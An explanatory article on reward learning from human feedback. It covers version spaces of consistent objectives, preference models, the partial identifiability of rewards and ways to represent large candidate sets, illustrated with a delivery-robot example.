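# Keeping every objective consistent with human feedback and acting safely across all of them

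## What does it mean to keep every objective that fits the feedback?

In reward learning, a branch of machine learning, a machine infers a person's goals from their choices, corrections or examples. The field exists because people find it hard to write a goal down completely. For example, an instruction to fetch things quickly doesn't mention protecting the carpet or anything else the speaker took for granted. Feedback solves part of this problem because people can often recognise good behaviour they could not have specified. But a modest amount of feedback usually fits many goals. In most methods, the machine picks the goal that fits best and pursues it. In a smaller group of methods, it keeps every goal that still fits, looks for behaviour that is acceptable under all of them, and asks further questions to rule some out.

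### Objectives, behaviour and feedback

An objective is a rule that scores outcomes or behaviour, and its formal version is a reward function. In the usual set-up, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), the reward function assigns a number R(s, a) to taking action a in state s. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead defines reward on outcomes alone, so how an outcome came about does not affect its score.

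A policy is a rule that says what to do in each situation. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a stretch of behaviour that runs from state to action to next state until it ends. The trajectory's return is its total reward,

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

where τ is the trajectory and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. The best policy for a reward function is the one with the highest expected return. Change the reward function and the best policy may change with it.

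Most of the literature deals with two kinds of feedback. In a comparison, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. In a demonstration, the person performs the task. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices from a set of options. For a comparison the set is explicit and has two members. For a demonstration it is implicit, and contains every trajectory that the person could have shown. If the person always chooses the best option, each kind of feedback turns into a constraint on the reward function:

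- comparison: R(chosen) ≥ R(rejected)
- demonstration: R(shown) ≥ R(τ) for every trajectory τ that the person could have shown

A demonstration therefore implies many inequalities at once. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which a robot has to reach a goal and a rug lies in the way. A comparison between two paths that both end at the goal rules out reward functions that favour crossing the rug, but leaves open whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration also shows that reaching the goal is good, because the person could have stopped short of it and did not. However, these inequalities depend on a guess about which options the person had, since nobody observes the implicit set. If the guess is wrong, the inequalities are wrong as well.

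In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much ambiguity each kind of feedback leaves, using the volume of the region of reward weights that satisfy the feedback. With five pieces of feedback of a single kind, demonstrations left the smallest region in their test environment. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest region, ahead of corrections, demonstrations and emergency stops. Comparisons can order any two trajectories, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only places one trajectory above the rest.

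### Version spaces and candidate elimination

The idea of keeping everything that fits is much older than this work on rewards. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a method for finding all the rules consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, without backtracking. Mitchell discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

The hypothesis class is the set of all hypotheses that the method can represent before it is given any data. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland define a hypothesis as consistent with a set of examples if and only if it gives each example the correct label. The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that are consistent with all the examples so far.

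The simplest way to compute a version space is called list-then-eliminate. It lists every hypothesis, then goes through the examples one at a time and removes each hypothesis that contradicts the current example. The order of the examples doesn't affect the result. The method never needs to restore a hypothesis, because one that contradicts an example will always contradict it.

Candidate elimination reaches the same result without the list. It works when some hypotheses are more general than others, so that the two edges of the version space, its most specific and most general hypotheses, determine everything in between. Slides for the textbook *Machine Learning* by Mitchell (1997) show a version space of six rules about the conditions on a given day. The most specific rule requires a sunny sky, warm air and a strong wind. The two most general rules require only a sunny sky, or only warm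 air. The other three rules (sunny and warm, sunny and windy, warm and windy) lie between these edges, so the algorithm does not store them. This saves little memory here, but a lot when the version space contains millions of rules. When a new positive example does not fit a rule on the specific edge, the algorithm loosens that rule just enough to include it. When a negative example fits a rule on the general edge, the algorithm tightens that rule just enough to exclude it. In both cases, it also discards any rule on the opposite edge that the new example contradicts.

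Carrying this over to objectives takes little more than a change of nouns. The hypotheses are now reward functions, and each example is a person's answer to a comparison. A candidate is consistent with the answer if it scores the chosen trajectory at least as high as the rejected one. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, describe each answer as a cut. If Θᵢ is the current version space and Cᵢ is the set of candidates that agree with the latest batch of answers, then

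Θᵢ₊₁ = Θᵢ ∩ Cᵢ

and every version space lies inside the one before it. A candidate that scores the two trajectories equally survives whichever answer the person gives.

### A delivery robot with four candidates

Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel to someone's door. It can go Fast, go Slow or Wait. The fast route crosses a flower bed and the slow route goes round it. Before any feedback, the robot's hypothesis class contains four objectives, each of which gives every action a value.

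| Candidate | Fast | Slow | Wait | A plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | The person wants the parcel, the sooner the better. |
| r2 | 6 | −1 | 0 | The parcel is hot food, and a cold meal is slightly worse than none. |
| r3 | −6 | 4 | 0 | The person wants the parcel but minds the flower bed. |
| r4 | −10 | −12 | 0 | The person wants quiet, and the slow trip makes noise for longer. |

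The person has already compared two of the robot's past trips. On the first, the robot promptly brought a parcel up a short paved path with no flowers nearby. On the second, it turned back at the gate with the parcel still on board. The person preferred the first trip. Candidate r4 scores the second trip higher because it was quieter, so the cut removes r4. Candidates r1, r2 and r3 agree with the person's answer and remain in the version space.

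Suppose a method must choose a single objective and chooses r1, which agrees with the only answer in the feedback. The best action under r1 is Fast, with a value of 10, so the robot goes Fast. If the person's real objective is r3, the robot has driven through the flower bed for a value of −6, when the slow route would have been worth 4. The method's mistake was to drop r3 without any evidence against it. More computing power would not have helped, because the robot optimised r1 perfectly.

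### From rewards to noisy answers

Why would anyone design a method that drops candidates in this way? Part of the reason is that real people do not answer like the person in the example. They misread clips and waver between options that are nearly as good as each other. A method that expects this needs a model of how answers depend on rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo first set it out in 1928, in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

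pᵢⱼ = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

One of the routes in their title starts from a condition on odds. If the odds of choosing A over B are 3 to 1, and the odds of choosing B over C are 2 to 1, the odds of choosing A over C must be 6 to 1. Any set of choice probabilities that satisfies this rule fits the formula.

To apply the model to trajectories, let the strength of a trajectory be the exponential of its return. The probability that a person picks trajectory A over trajectory B is then

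P(A ≻ B) = exp(β R(A)) / (exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B)))

where β, in the notation of Jeon and colleagues, says how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the answers are coin flips. At β = 1, two trajectories with equal returns split the answers evenly, a gap of 1 gives the better trajectory a 73% chance, and a gap of 6, which is the gap between Fast and Slow under r1, gives it more than 99%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

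When an objective rates one option far above the other, the formula makes mistakes too unlikely, because people slip at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. Under r3, the plain formula with β = 1 gives about a 1 in 22,000 chance that the person will pick Fast over Slow, so one careless click would nearly rule out r3. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. That raises the probability of the same click to about 5%, so r3 remains plausible.

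Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object to a more basic assumption, that people judge a clip by the reward summed over it. They describe one clip in which a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash, and another in which the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it leaves out the crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best decisions available. In a grid-world task with human judges, their model predicted the answers better than summed reward did. That is a single, fairly simple task, though the car example is hard to dismiss. The objection also applies to version spaces, because the inequality that makes each cut usually relies on the same summed reward,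 so a sensible answer about the two cars could eliminate the true objective.

### One objective, a distribution or the whole set

Given a model of the answers, the most common way to use them is to find a point estimate, the single objective that fits them best. Kaufmann and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model the "prevalent approach" to learning from comparisons. Fitting it by maximum likelihood means choosing the reward function R that makes the recorded answers most probable, by maximising the product of P(chosen ≻ rejected) over all the comparisons. The system that Christiano and colleagues built runs three processes side by side. A policy trains towards the current reward estimate, a person compares pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward estimate is refitted to all the comparisons so far. The estimate averages several networks, but the policy still pursues that single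 average. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

This method is still in use. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes it as common practice to fit a neural network to people's choices and infer from it one proxy reward for the agent to optimise. For language models, *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) likewise assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and trains a reward model by maximum likelihood.

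A second approach keeps a probability distribution over objectives. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to derive such a distribution. The update is Bayes' rule:

P(r | answer) ∝ P(answer | r) × P(r)

Here P(r) is the weight of candidate r before the answer, and the Bradley–Terry model can supply P(answer | r). Jeon and colleagues note that the calculation is often intractable for rich classes of reward function, which is one reason much of the field approximates it or computes only the maximum-likelihood fit.

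The third approach keeps the full consistent set and gives its members no weights. This approach also has a long history in reward learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, an early paper on learning from demonstrations, begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Jeon and colleagues show how the set relates to the probability model. As β grows without limit, the person's chance of picking anything but a best option approaches zero, and each answer becomes an inequality. The version space is the set of candidates that satisfy all the inequalities.

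Suppose the robot's owner also says that a slow trip is better than waiting. With β = 1, the probability of that answer is about 98% under r1 and r3, but about 27% under r2.

| Method | After the answer "Slow is better than Wait" |
|---|---|
| Point estimate | r1 or r3, which tie exactly |
| Distribution, starting from equal weights | r1 44%, r2 12%, r3 44% |
| Consistent set | r1 and r3 |

r1 and r3 tie because both give Slow a value of 4 and Wait a value of 0. A method that must return one objective breaks the tie using something other than the feedback, such as where its training happened to start, and that choice decides whether the robot crosses the flower bed. Kaufmann and colleagues identify the general problem. Fitting selects a function for how well it predicts comparisons, but the machine then uses that function to train an agent, and a function that predicts comparisons well can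 still be poor for training.

The distribution and the set both keep r3, and they part company over r2. The distribution keeps r2 at a reduced weight, which is prudent if the person might have misspoken. The set drops r2 altogether. In return, the set needs no prior weights and no value for β, and a candidate does not fade from view merely because someone gave it a low weight at the start. How to act on either one is a separate choice, since r1 and r3 still recommend different trips. (The extra answer was only for illustration. The robot's version space is still r1, r2 and r3.)

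### Two assumptions

The exact method permanently removes a candidate the first time it disagrees with an answer. It assumes that every answer is correct, meaning that it agrees with the person's true objective, and that the true objective was in the hypothesis class from the start (realizability). Xie and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the true objective stays in the version space after every cut. This is because a cut removes only candidates that disagree with an answer, and the true objective never disagrees with a correct one.

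Neither assumption is safe in practice. Xie and colleagues also prove that a single false answer permanently removes the true objective. If the person had picked the abandoned trip by mistake, the robot would have kept only r4 and would never set out again. A failure of realizability can be harder to notice. For example, a person might care about the flower bed and also be expecting hot food, so that the true values are −6 for Fast, −1 for Slow and 0 for Wait. A correct answer about the two past trips would still leave r1, r2 and r3, but the right action is Wait, which is not the best action under any of the three.

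## Why does feedback leave more than one objective, however much of it there is?

The version space may never shrink to one objective, even if every answer is correct and the hypothesis class contains the true objective. The delivery robot still has candidates r1, r2 and r3. Two more questions would separate them, because only r3 scores Slow above Fast and only r2 scores Wait above Slow. More data removes this kind of ambiguity. But suppose we add a candidate r5 that doubles every value in r1, so that Fast scores 20, Slow 8 and Wait 0. Both r1 and r5 put the three actions in the same order, so any answer that contradicts one contradicts the other, and no number of these questions can separate them.

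Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions would fit even unlimited feedback equally well. For each kind of feedback, they work out which changes to a reward function would leave the feedback unchanged, so that no amount of it could reveal them.

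### Changes that leave the best behaviour alone

The simplest change is to multiply every reward by a positive number c. This also multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of trajectories and the best policy stay the same.

Adding a constant k to the reward at every step raises the total for every endless trajectory by the same amount, k + γk + γ²k + … = k/(1 − γ), so their order stays the same. The order also stays the same if all trajectories stop after the same number of steps, but it may change if the agent's behaviour decides when the task ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. A two-step route scores −2 and a ten-step route −10, so the agent should take the shorter route. Adding 2 to every step changes the scores to 2 and 10, so the agent should never reach the goal. Comparisons between clips of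 equal length cannot reveal the change, because both clips gain the same amount. In grid worlds that end at a goal, Knox and colleagues found that learning from summed reward did catastrophically badly unless they corrected for this.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. It adds a term that depends on where a step starts and where it ends:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that the action leads to. The potential Φ can give any number to each state, except that it must be 0 wherever the task ends. Over a whole trajectory the extra terms are

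[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The return of every trajectory that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount. Adding a constant k is the special case in which Φ equals −k/(1 − γ) in every state. That potential is not 0 where a task ends, which is why the constant could reverse the goal in the grid.

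For example, suppose a robot is at a gate or a door, and at each step it can stay or move to the other. Let γ = 0.5, Φ(gate) = 2 and Φ(door) = 6.

| Step | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the gate | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Gate to door | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| Stay at the door | 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 0 |
| Door to gate | 0 | 1 − 6 = −5 | −5 |

Starting from the gate, the robot might go to the door and stay there, wait one step before doing so, or never leave. These plans return 3, 2.5 and 2 under R, and 1, 0.5 and 0 under R′. Each return is lower by Φ(gate) under R′, so going straight to the door is still best. From the door, staying is best under both reward functions, even though R rewards the robot for being at the door and R′ rewards it only for setting off.

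*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, published in 1999, proved that shaping always preserves the best policy. It also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, any change other than shaping and positive scaling may make a bad policy look best. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the first result to work by Porteus in 1975 and add that the converse was derived only for environments whose transitions satisfy a completeness condition. In a single known environment, many more changes preserve the best policy. In the example, the reward for staying at the gate could rise from 1 to anything below 1.5 without changing what the robot should do.

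### The feasible reward set

In inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations, the version space is called the feasible reward set. Ng and Russell (2000) showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that linear inequalities describe this set exactly.

Let each state have a reward and list these rewards in a vector R. Call the demonstrated action in every state a₁. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under a₁, and Pₐ holds them for some other action a. The value V of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

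V = R + γP₁V, which gives V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. The demonstrated policy is optimal if and only if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives this step from the standard condition for an optimal policy:

P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

Substituting for V gives the condition in the form that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes from Ng and Russell:

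(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Each row is one linear inequality on the rewards, and this makes it possible to store the set without listing its members.

Suppose that every state has the same reward k. Every state then has the same value, k/(1 − γ). The probabilities in each row of P₁ and Pₐ add up to 1, so P₁V and PₐV both equal k/(1 − γ), and their difference is 0. The condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true. This holds whatever the demonstrator did, so a constant reward fits every possible demonstration. Such rewards are degenerate because they fit the behaviour only by making all behaviour equally good.

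Let the gate and door states have rewards g and d, and suppose the demonstrator goes to the door and stays. The inequalities reduce to d ≥ g, which leaves half of the plane of possible rewards, including every case with d = g. That half also includes d = 1 and g = 0, where the demonstrator likes the door, and d = 0 and g = −1, where the demonstrator dislikes the gate. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses much the same example to introduce the problem.

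Ng and Russell dealt with degenerate rewards by choosing the reward function that most clearly separates the demonstrated policy from its alternatives, with a penalty that favours small rewards in few states. This is a sensible way to pick a single reward function, but the demonstrations do not support the choice. A method that keeps the whole set of consistent reward functions could require strict inequalities, but that would remove d = g and leave d = g + 0.0001, which is hardly more informative.

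### What each kind of feedback can settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out the undetectable changes for many kinds of feedback in a fixed environment. Besides scaling and shaping, they describe a change that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same, here called redistribution. "Noisy" in the table means that people err according to the exponential formula, with a known β. (If β is unknown, doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same answers.)

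| Unlimited feedback | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |
| Noisy demonstrations | Shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
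| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Scaling and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order and sign of the rewards |

Comparing clips can reveal shaping because a clip may stop before the potentials cancel. For example, one single-step clip might show the robot staying at the gate, and another might show it setting off for the door. R gives them 1 and 0, and R′ gives them 0 and 1, so a single answer distinguishes R from R′. But this relies on people judging a clip by the reward inside it. Someone whose true objective is R might well prefer the second clip because it leads to the door, and the cut would then remove R. We would expect that answer if people judge the decisions in a clip, as Knox and colleagues propose. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this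 kind determine which policies are optimal, whether or not the answers contain errors.

Noisy comparisons narrow down the objective more than error-free ones, because the rate of errors shows how large the gap between two options is, while an error-free answer shows only which is better. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds, where losing is worth −10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if winning is worth 11, but −0.5 if winning is worth 9, so it is better than the safe action only in the first case. A person who never errs ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their comparisons of outcomes cannot show whether to gamble.

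In practice the errors would not help much here, because they are so rare. With β = 1, the person mistakenly picks safety over winning about once in 60,000 answers if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,000 if it is worth 9. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends on errors following the assumed formula exactly. For a version space, which treats answers as error-free, a better remedy is to ask about the gamble itself, since one answer to "would you rather take the risk or play safe?" is enough to tell the two values apart.

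For noisy demonstrators, the set of fitting rewards has a strikingly simple form. Shehab and colleagues consider an expert who is optimal except for a built-in preference for randomness, and whose reward may change over time. If πₜ(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s at time t, the rewards that fit are exactly

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

where E is the average over next states and ν can be any function of state and time that is 0 at the end. The first term comes from the demonstrations and the rest is shaping, with −ν as the potential. Every choice of ν yields another reward that explains the expert perfectly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in this case, and states that it remains "regardless of how rich the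 data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite lists of states and actions. There too, the only other freedom is in the rewards of steps that the expert never takes.

### Narrowing the set

Assumptions can narrow the set of objectives further when more feedback cannot. In one case, Shehab and colleagues assume that the reward rarely changes over time, and give an algorithm that finds a reward with the fewest possible changes. In another, they assume that a few unknown features account for the whole reward, and search for the smallest number that suffices. Both assumptions are plausible for many tasks, but if the true objective is complicated, these methods would select a simpler one that fits the feedback equally well.

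Imperfect demonstrators can narrow the set too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that watching several weaker experts alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the ambiguity. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. Each demonstrator comes with a number ε, an upper limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best. A reward function r stays in the set if, for every demonstrator,

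best possible return under r − demonstrator's return under r ≤ ε

This is again a set of linear constraints, so each new demonstrator acts as a further cut.

The delivery robot shows how poor behaviour can reveal good behaviour. Suppose a demonstrator always waits, and someone vouches that waiting earns at most 5 less reward than the best action. The shortfall is 10 under r1, 6 under r2 and 4 under r3, so only r3 fits the limit. The best action under r3 is the slow route, which the demonstrator never took. The limit has to be about right, though, because a limit of 8 would also allow r2, and a limit of 3 would rule out all three candidates. The scale of the rewards matters too, since dividing r1 by ten would reduce its shortfall to 1. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

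They prove two guarantees, both assuming that no declared limit excludes a reward they want to recover. In the first, the error is small if the limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The second needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every seriously wrong reward must conflict with at least one demonstrator whose limit is nearly tight. They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 teleporting portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the learned reward, truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. A standard method that fits one reward by maximum likelihood barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because in most of its data people ignored most of the portals.

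Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using demonstrators who each knew one tool. The learned model rated the correct response above one with at most one error 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-likelihood method averaged 32%, worse than a constant reward would do. These results are encouraging, but their method for the language model replaces the hard constraints with penalties and learns a single scoring function, so it doesn't maintain the set of objectives consistent with the feedback. It also needs the limits, which Kim and colleagues suggest tuning by trial when they are unknown.

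### When leftover ambiguity does harm

Much of the remaining ambiguity may not matter. Skalse and colleagues count ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same result in that use. The robot will choose Fast whether it optimises r1 or r5, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Scale and constants do matter, however, to a machine that compares values across candidates, as a worst-case rule does. In a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback they studied are enough to find an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons, which version spaces assume, are the notable exception, as the gamble shows.

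Ambiguity that is harmless in the environment where a robot learned its rewards can cause a fault when the environment changes. In the gate and door example, the robot might have learned R′ as a list of rewards for actions, with 0 for staying at the gate and 1 for setting off. Then someone blocks the path, so that a robot that sets off stays where it is. Under R, it should stop trying and collect 1 per step at the gate. Under the learned list, it earns 1 for every attempt and 0 for staying, so it pushes against the barrier for ever. If the robot had calculated the shaping term from the state it actually reached, as the formula does, a failed attempt would have earned 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, against 0 for staying, and it would have stayed at the gate.

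Redistribution cannot be fixed this way. Suppose a short cut ends on dry ground half the time and in mud the other half. One candidate reward function gives dry ground 2 and mud −2, and another gives dry ground −2 and mud 2. The short cut averages 0 under both, so demonstrations cannot distinguish them. After rain, the chance of mud rises to 90%, and the short cut is worth −1.6 under the first candidate and 1.6 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on where an action leads, demonstrations place no limit on an action's average reward wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one.

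That is a worst case, and a set of candidates might disagree only slightly in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much the candidates disagree. For each intended use, such as planning in a changed environment, they define the loss a choice would incur if each candidate were true, then find the choice whose largest loss is smallest. In a toy driving task, they estimated how strongly a simulated person preferred one driving policy to another. The true figure was 0.39, and after six pieces of feedback the remaining candidates gave values from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary candidate from the set could be wrong by 1.64. If the smallest possible loss is still too large, the feedback is not enough for that use, and the machine can detect this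 before it acts.

Varied environments can reduce the ambiguity. If the robot's owner demonstrates what to do when the path is blocked, staying put contradicts the learned list, and a cut removes it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that noisy demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity that one environment leaves. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the idea to games, where a learner can create different environments by changing how it plays against the agent it is studying.

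Larian and colleagues show why extra feedback in one environment is no substitute for feedback in others. Feedback can reveal a preference only if the environment offers trajectories that differ in the relevant respect. If every route through a garden crosses exactly one flower bed, no feedback about those routes can show how much the owner minds people crossing the beds. In one pair of grids that differed only in layout, teaching in the first settled everything needed for the second, but teaching in the second left ambiguity that could cause failures in the first.

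Their algorithm first picks the environments that together expose the most constraints, and then picks the feedback to give in each. They tested it on 50 versions of each of two grid tasks, holding out ten versions of each. The learned rewards produced no regret on the held-out versions of one task and almost none on the other. Teaching took about 4 to 12 environments on average, depending on the task and the kind of feedback. Spreading the same amount of feedback at random left clear regret in both tasks. However, the algorithm assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward and how every training environment works. The held-out versions also came from the same generator as the training ones, so the result gives less assurance that the learned rewards would work after a change that none of the training environments contained.

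## How can a machine hold a set of objectives too large to list?

The delivery robot can list its four candidate objectives, but most hypothesis classes are too large to list. If an objective gives each of ten features of a trip one of five weights, there are 5¹⁰ possible objectives, nearly ten million. With twenty features there are about 95 trillion, and if the weights can take any value there are infinitely many. A machine can still keep every objective that fits the feedback by storing a description of the set instead of its members. The description is only useful if the machine can narrow it after each answer and use it to determine whether the remaining objectives agree about a choice.

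### Boundary sets

Candidate elimination can represent a set of hypotheses too large to list by storing only the most specific and most general ones. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) calls these the boundaries of the version space, and every hypothesis outside them is inconsistent with the examples.

Suppose the robot's owner accepts or rejects trips according to how loud they are. Each candidate objective is a noise limit, and a higher limit is more general because it accepts every trip that a lower one accepts. If the owner accepts a trip at 55 decibels and rejects one at 70, every limit from 55 up to but not including 70 fits both answers. Two numbers describe this infinite set, and each new answer changes at most one of them.

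A boundary can itself become too large to list. Suppose the robot records forty yes-or-no conditions for each trip, such as whether it shut the gate, and the owner's rule is that certain of these conditions must hold. The owner accepts a trip on which all forty held, then rejects twenty trips, each of which failed a separate pair of conditions and met all the others. The rule must therefore require one or both conditions from each pair, which leaves 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. There is only one most specific rule, which requires all forty conditions. But a most general rule requires exactly one condition from each pair, and there are 2²⁰ of those, just over a million. The 21 answers describe the same set of rules in 21 lines, so storing the answers would take much less space.

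Boundary sets also rely on an ordering from specific to general, which suits rules that sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable but not reward functions. For example, the candidates r1 and r3 disagree about whether Fast is better than Slow, and neither is more general than the other.

### Cutting a polytope

For many reward functions, storing the answers works very well. A linear reward function is a weighted sum of features:

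R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + …

Here φ(A) lists the feature totals of trajectory A, such as the minutes it saved, and w lists the weights, which are unknown. If a person prefers A to B, then R(A) ≥ R(B), which means

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0

The machine has both trajectories, so it can compute every number in the brackets. The weights that satisfy the inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. After several answers, the remaining weights are those in the region where the half-spaces overlap. If the weights also have upper and lower limits, this region is a polytope, a flat-sided shape that in two dimensions is a polygon.

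Let the two features be the minutes a trip saves and the number of flower beds it crosses, and let each weight lie between −1 and 1. The version space starts as a square with an area of 4. The owner then makes two comparisons:

| Answer | φ(A) − φ(B) | Cut | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of two trips along the paved path, the one that saves 2 minutes is better | (2, 0) | w₁ ≥ 0 | 2 |
| The slow route is better than a fast one that saves 2 minutes but crosses one bed | (−2, −1) | w₂ ≤ −2w₁ | ¼ |

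The remaining objectives form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and (½, −1). Under all of them, the owner doesn't mind speed, and crossing a flower bed is at least as bad as saving two minutes is good.

The triangle contains infinitely many objectives, but the machine can tell whether any of them rank two trips in opposite orders by checking only the three at the corners. This works because the difference in value between two trips is a linear function of w, so its largest and smallest values occur at corners. For example, suppose a new route saves 1 minute and crosses one bed. Its advantage over the slow route is w₁ + w₂, which is 0, −1 and −½ at the three corners, so the new route is not better under any objective in the triangle. If the route saves 4 minutes instead, its advantage is 4w₁ + w₂, which is 0, −1 and 1, so it is better under some objectives and worse under others.

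The corner at (0, 0) is a degenerate objective. After these two cuts, the machine can remove it by fixing w₂ at −1. The other candidates this removes differ only in scale from the ones it keeps, so nothing else is lost. The version space is then the range of w₁ from 0 to ½.

Each answer adds one inequality, so 1,000 answers about 20 features take only 20,000 numbers to store. But with 20 features, even the starting box has 2²⁰ corners. The machine therefore keeps the inequalities and finds the extreme values by linear programming, a standard method that doesn't need a list of corners. It can also discard redundant inequalities. For example, if the owner says that the slow route is better than the one that saves 1 minute and crosses a bed, the answer removes no candidates, because every candidate already ranked the two routes that way.

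The feasible reward set that Ng and Russell described for demonstrations has the same form, with one weight for each state. This form is limited by its features, which somebody has to choose in advance. Simple totals also ignore the order of events. For example, the owner may want the robot to shut the gate after going through, not before. Both orders have one passage and one shutting, so no weights on those two totals can tell them apart. An engineer could add a feature for the right order, but only after thinking of it. An objective written as a small program can combine general building blocks to express conditions that nobody listed beforehand.

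### Programs that share their parts

Programming by example is the field in which a computer writes a program from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. Its best-known product is FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel 2013 that completes a column after the user has typed an entry or two. A few examples can fit an enormous number of programs. Le, Raza and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, give a figure of up to 10⁵⁰ and explain how a structure called a version-space algebra stores them all. It is a network with three kinds of node:

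- A leaf lists some programs one by one.
- A union contains every program in any of the nodes below it.
- A join applies one operation, such as gluing two pieces of text together, to every combination of programs from the nodes below it.

One of their examples turns the phone number 323-708-7700 into (323) 708-7700. In a simplified version, a program could produce the 323 as fixed text, as the first three characters of the input, or as its first run of digits. It could produce the 708-7700 as fixed text, as characters 5 to 12, or as everything after the first punctuation mark. Joining these two lists represents nine programs but stores only six parts. A second example turns 555.988.0139 into (555) 988.0139, which rules out both fixed-text options and leaves four programs. The saving grows with the number of places to fill. With ten places and ten options for each, a hundred parts represent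 ten billion programs.

The structure also means that narrowing the set again takes less computation. Le and colleagues convert the surviving set into a smaller programming language that can express only the programs that still fit. Unions become alternatives in its grammar, joins become operations, and leaves become lists of permitted values. The next search runs inside this language, so it has to check only the newest example. The computer is still performing the same intersection as in any version space, but it works on the parts of the structure.

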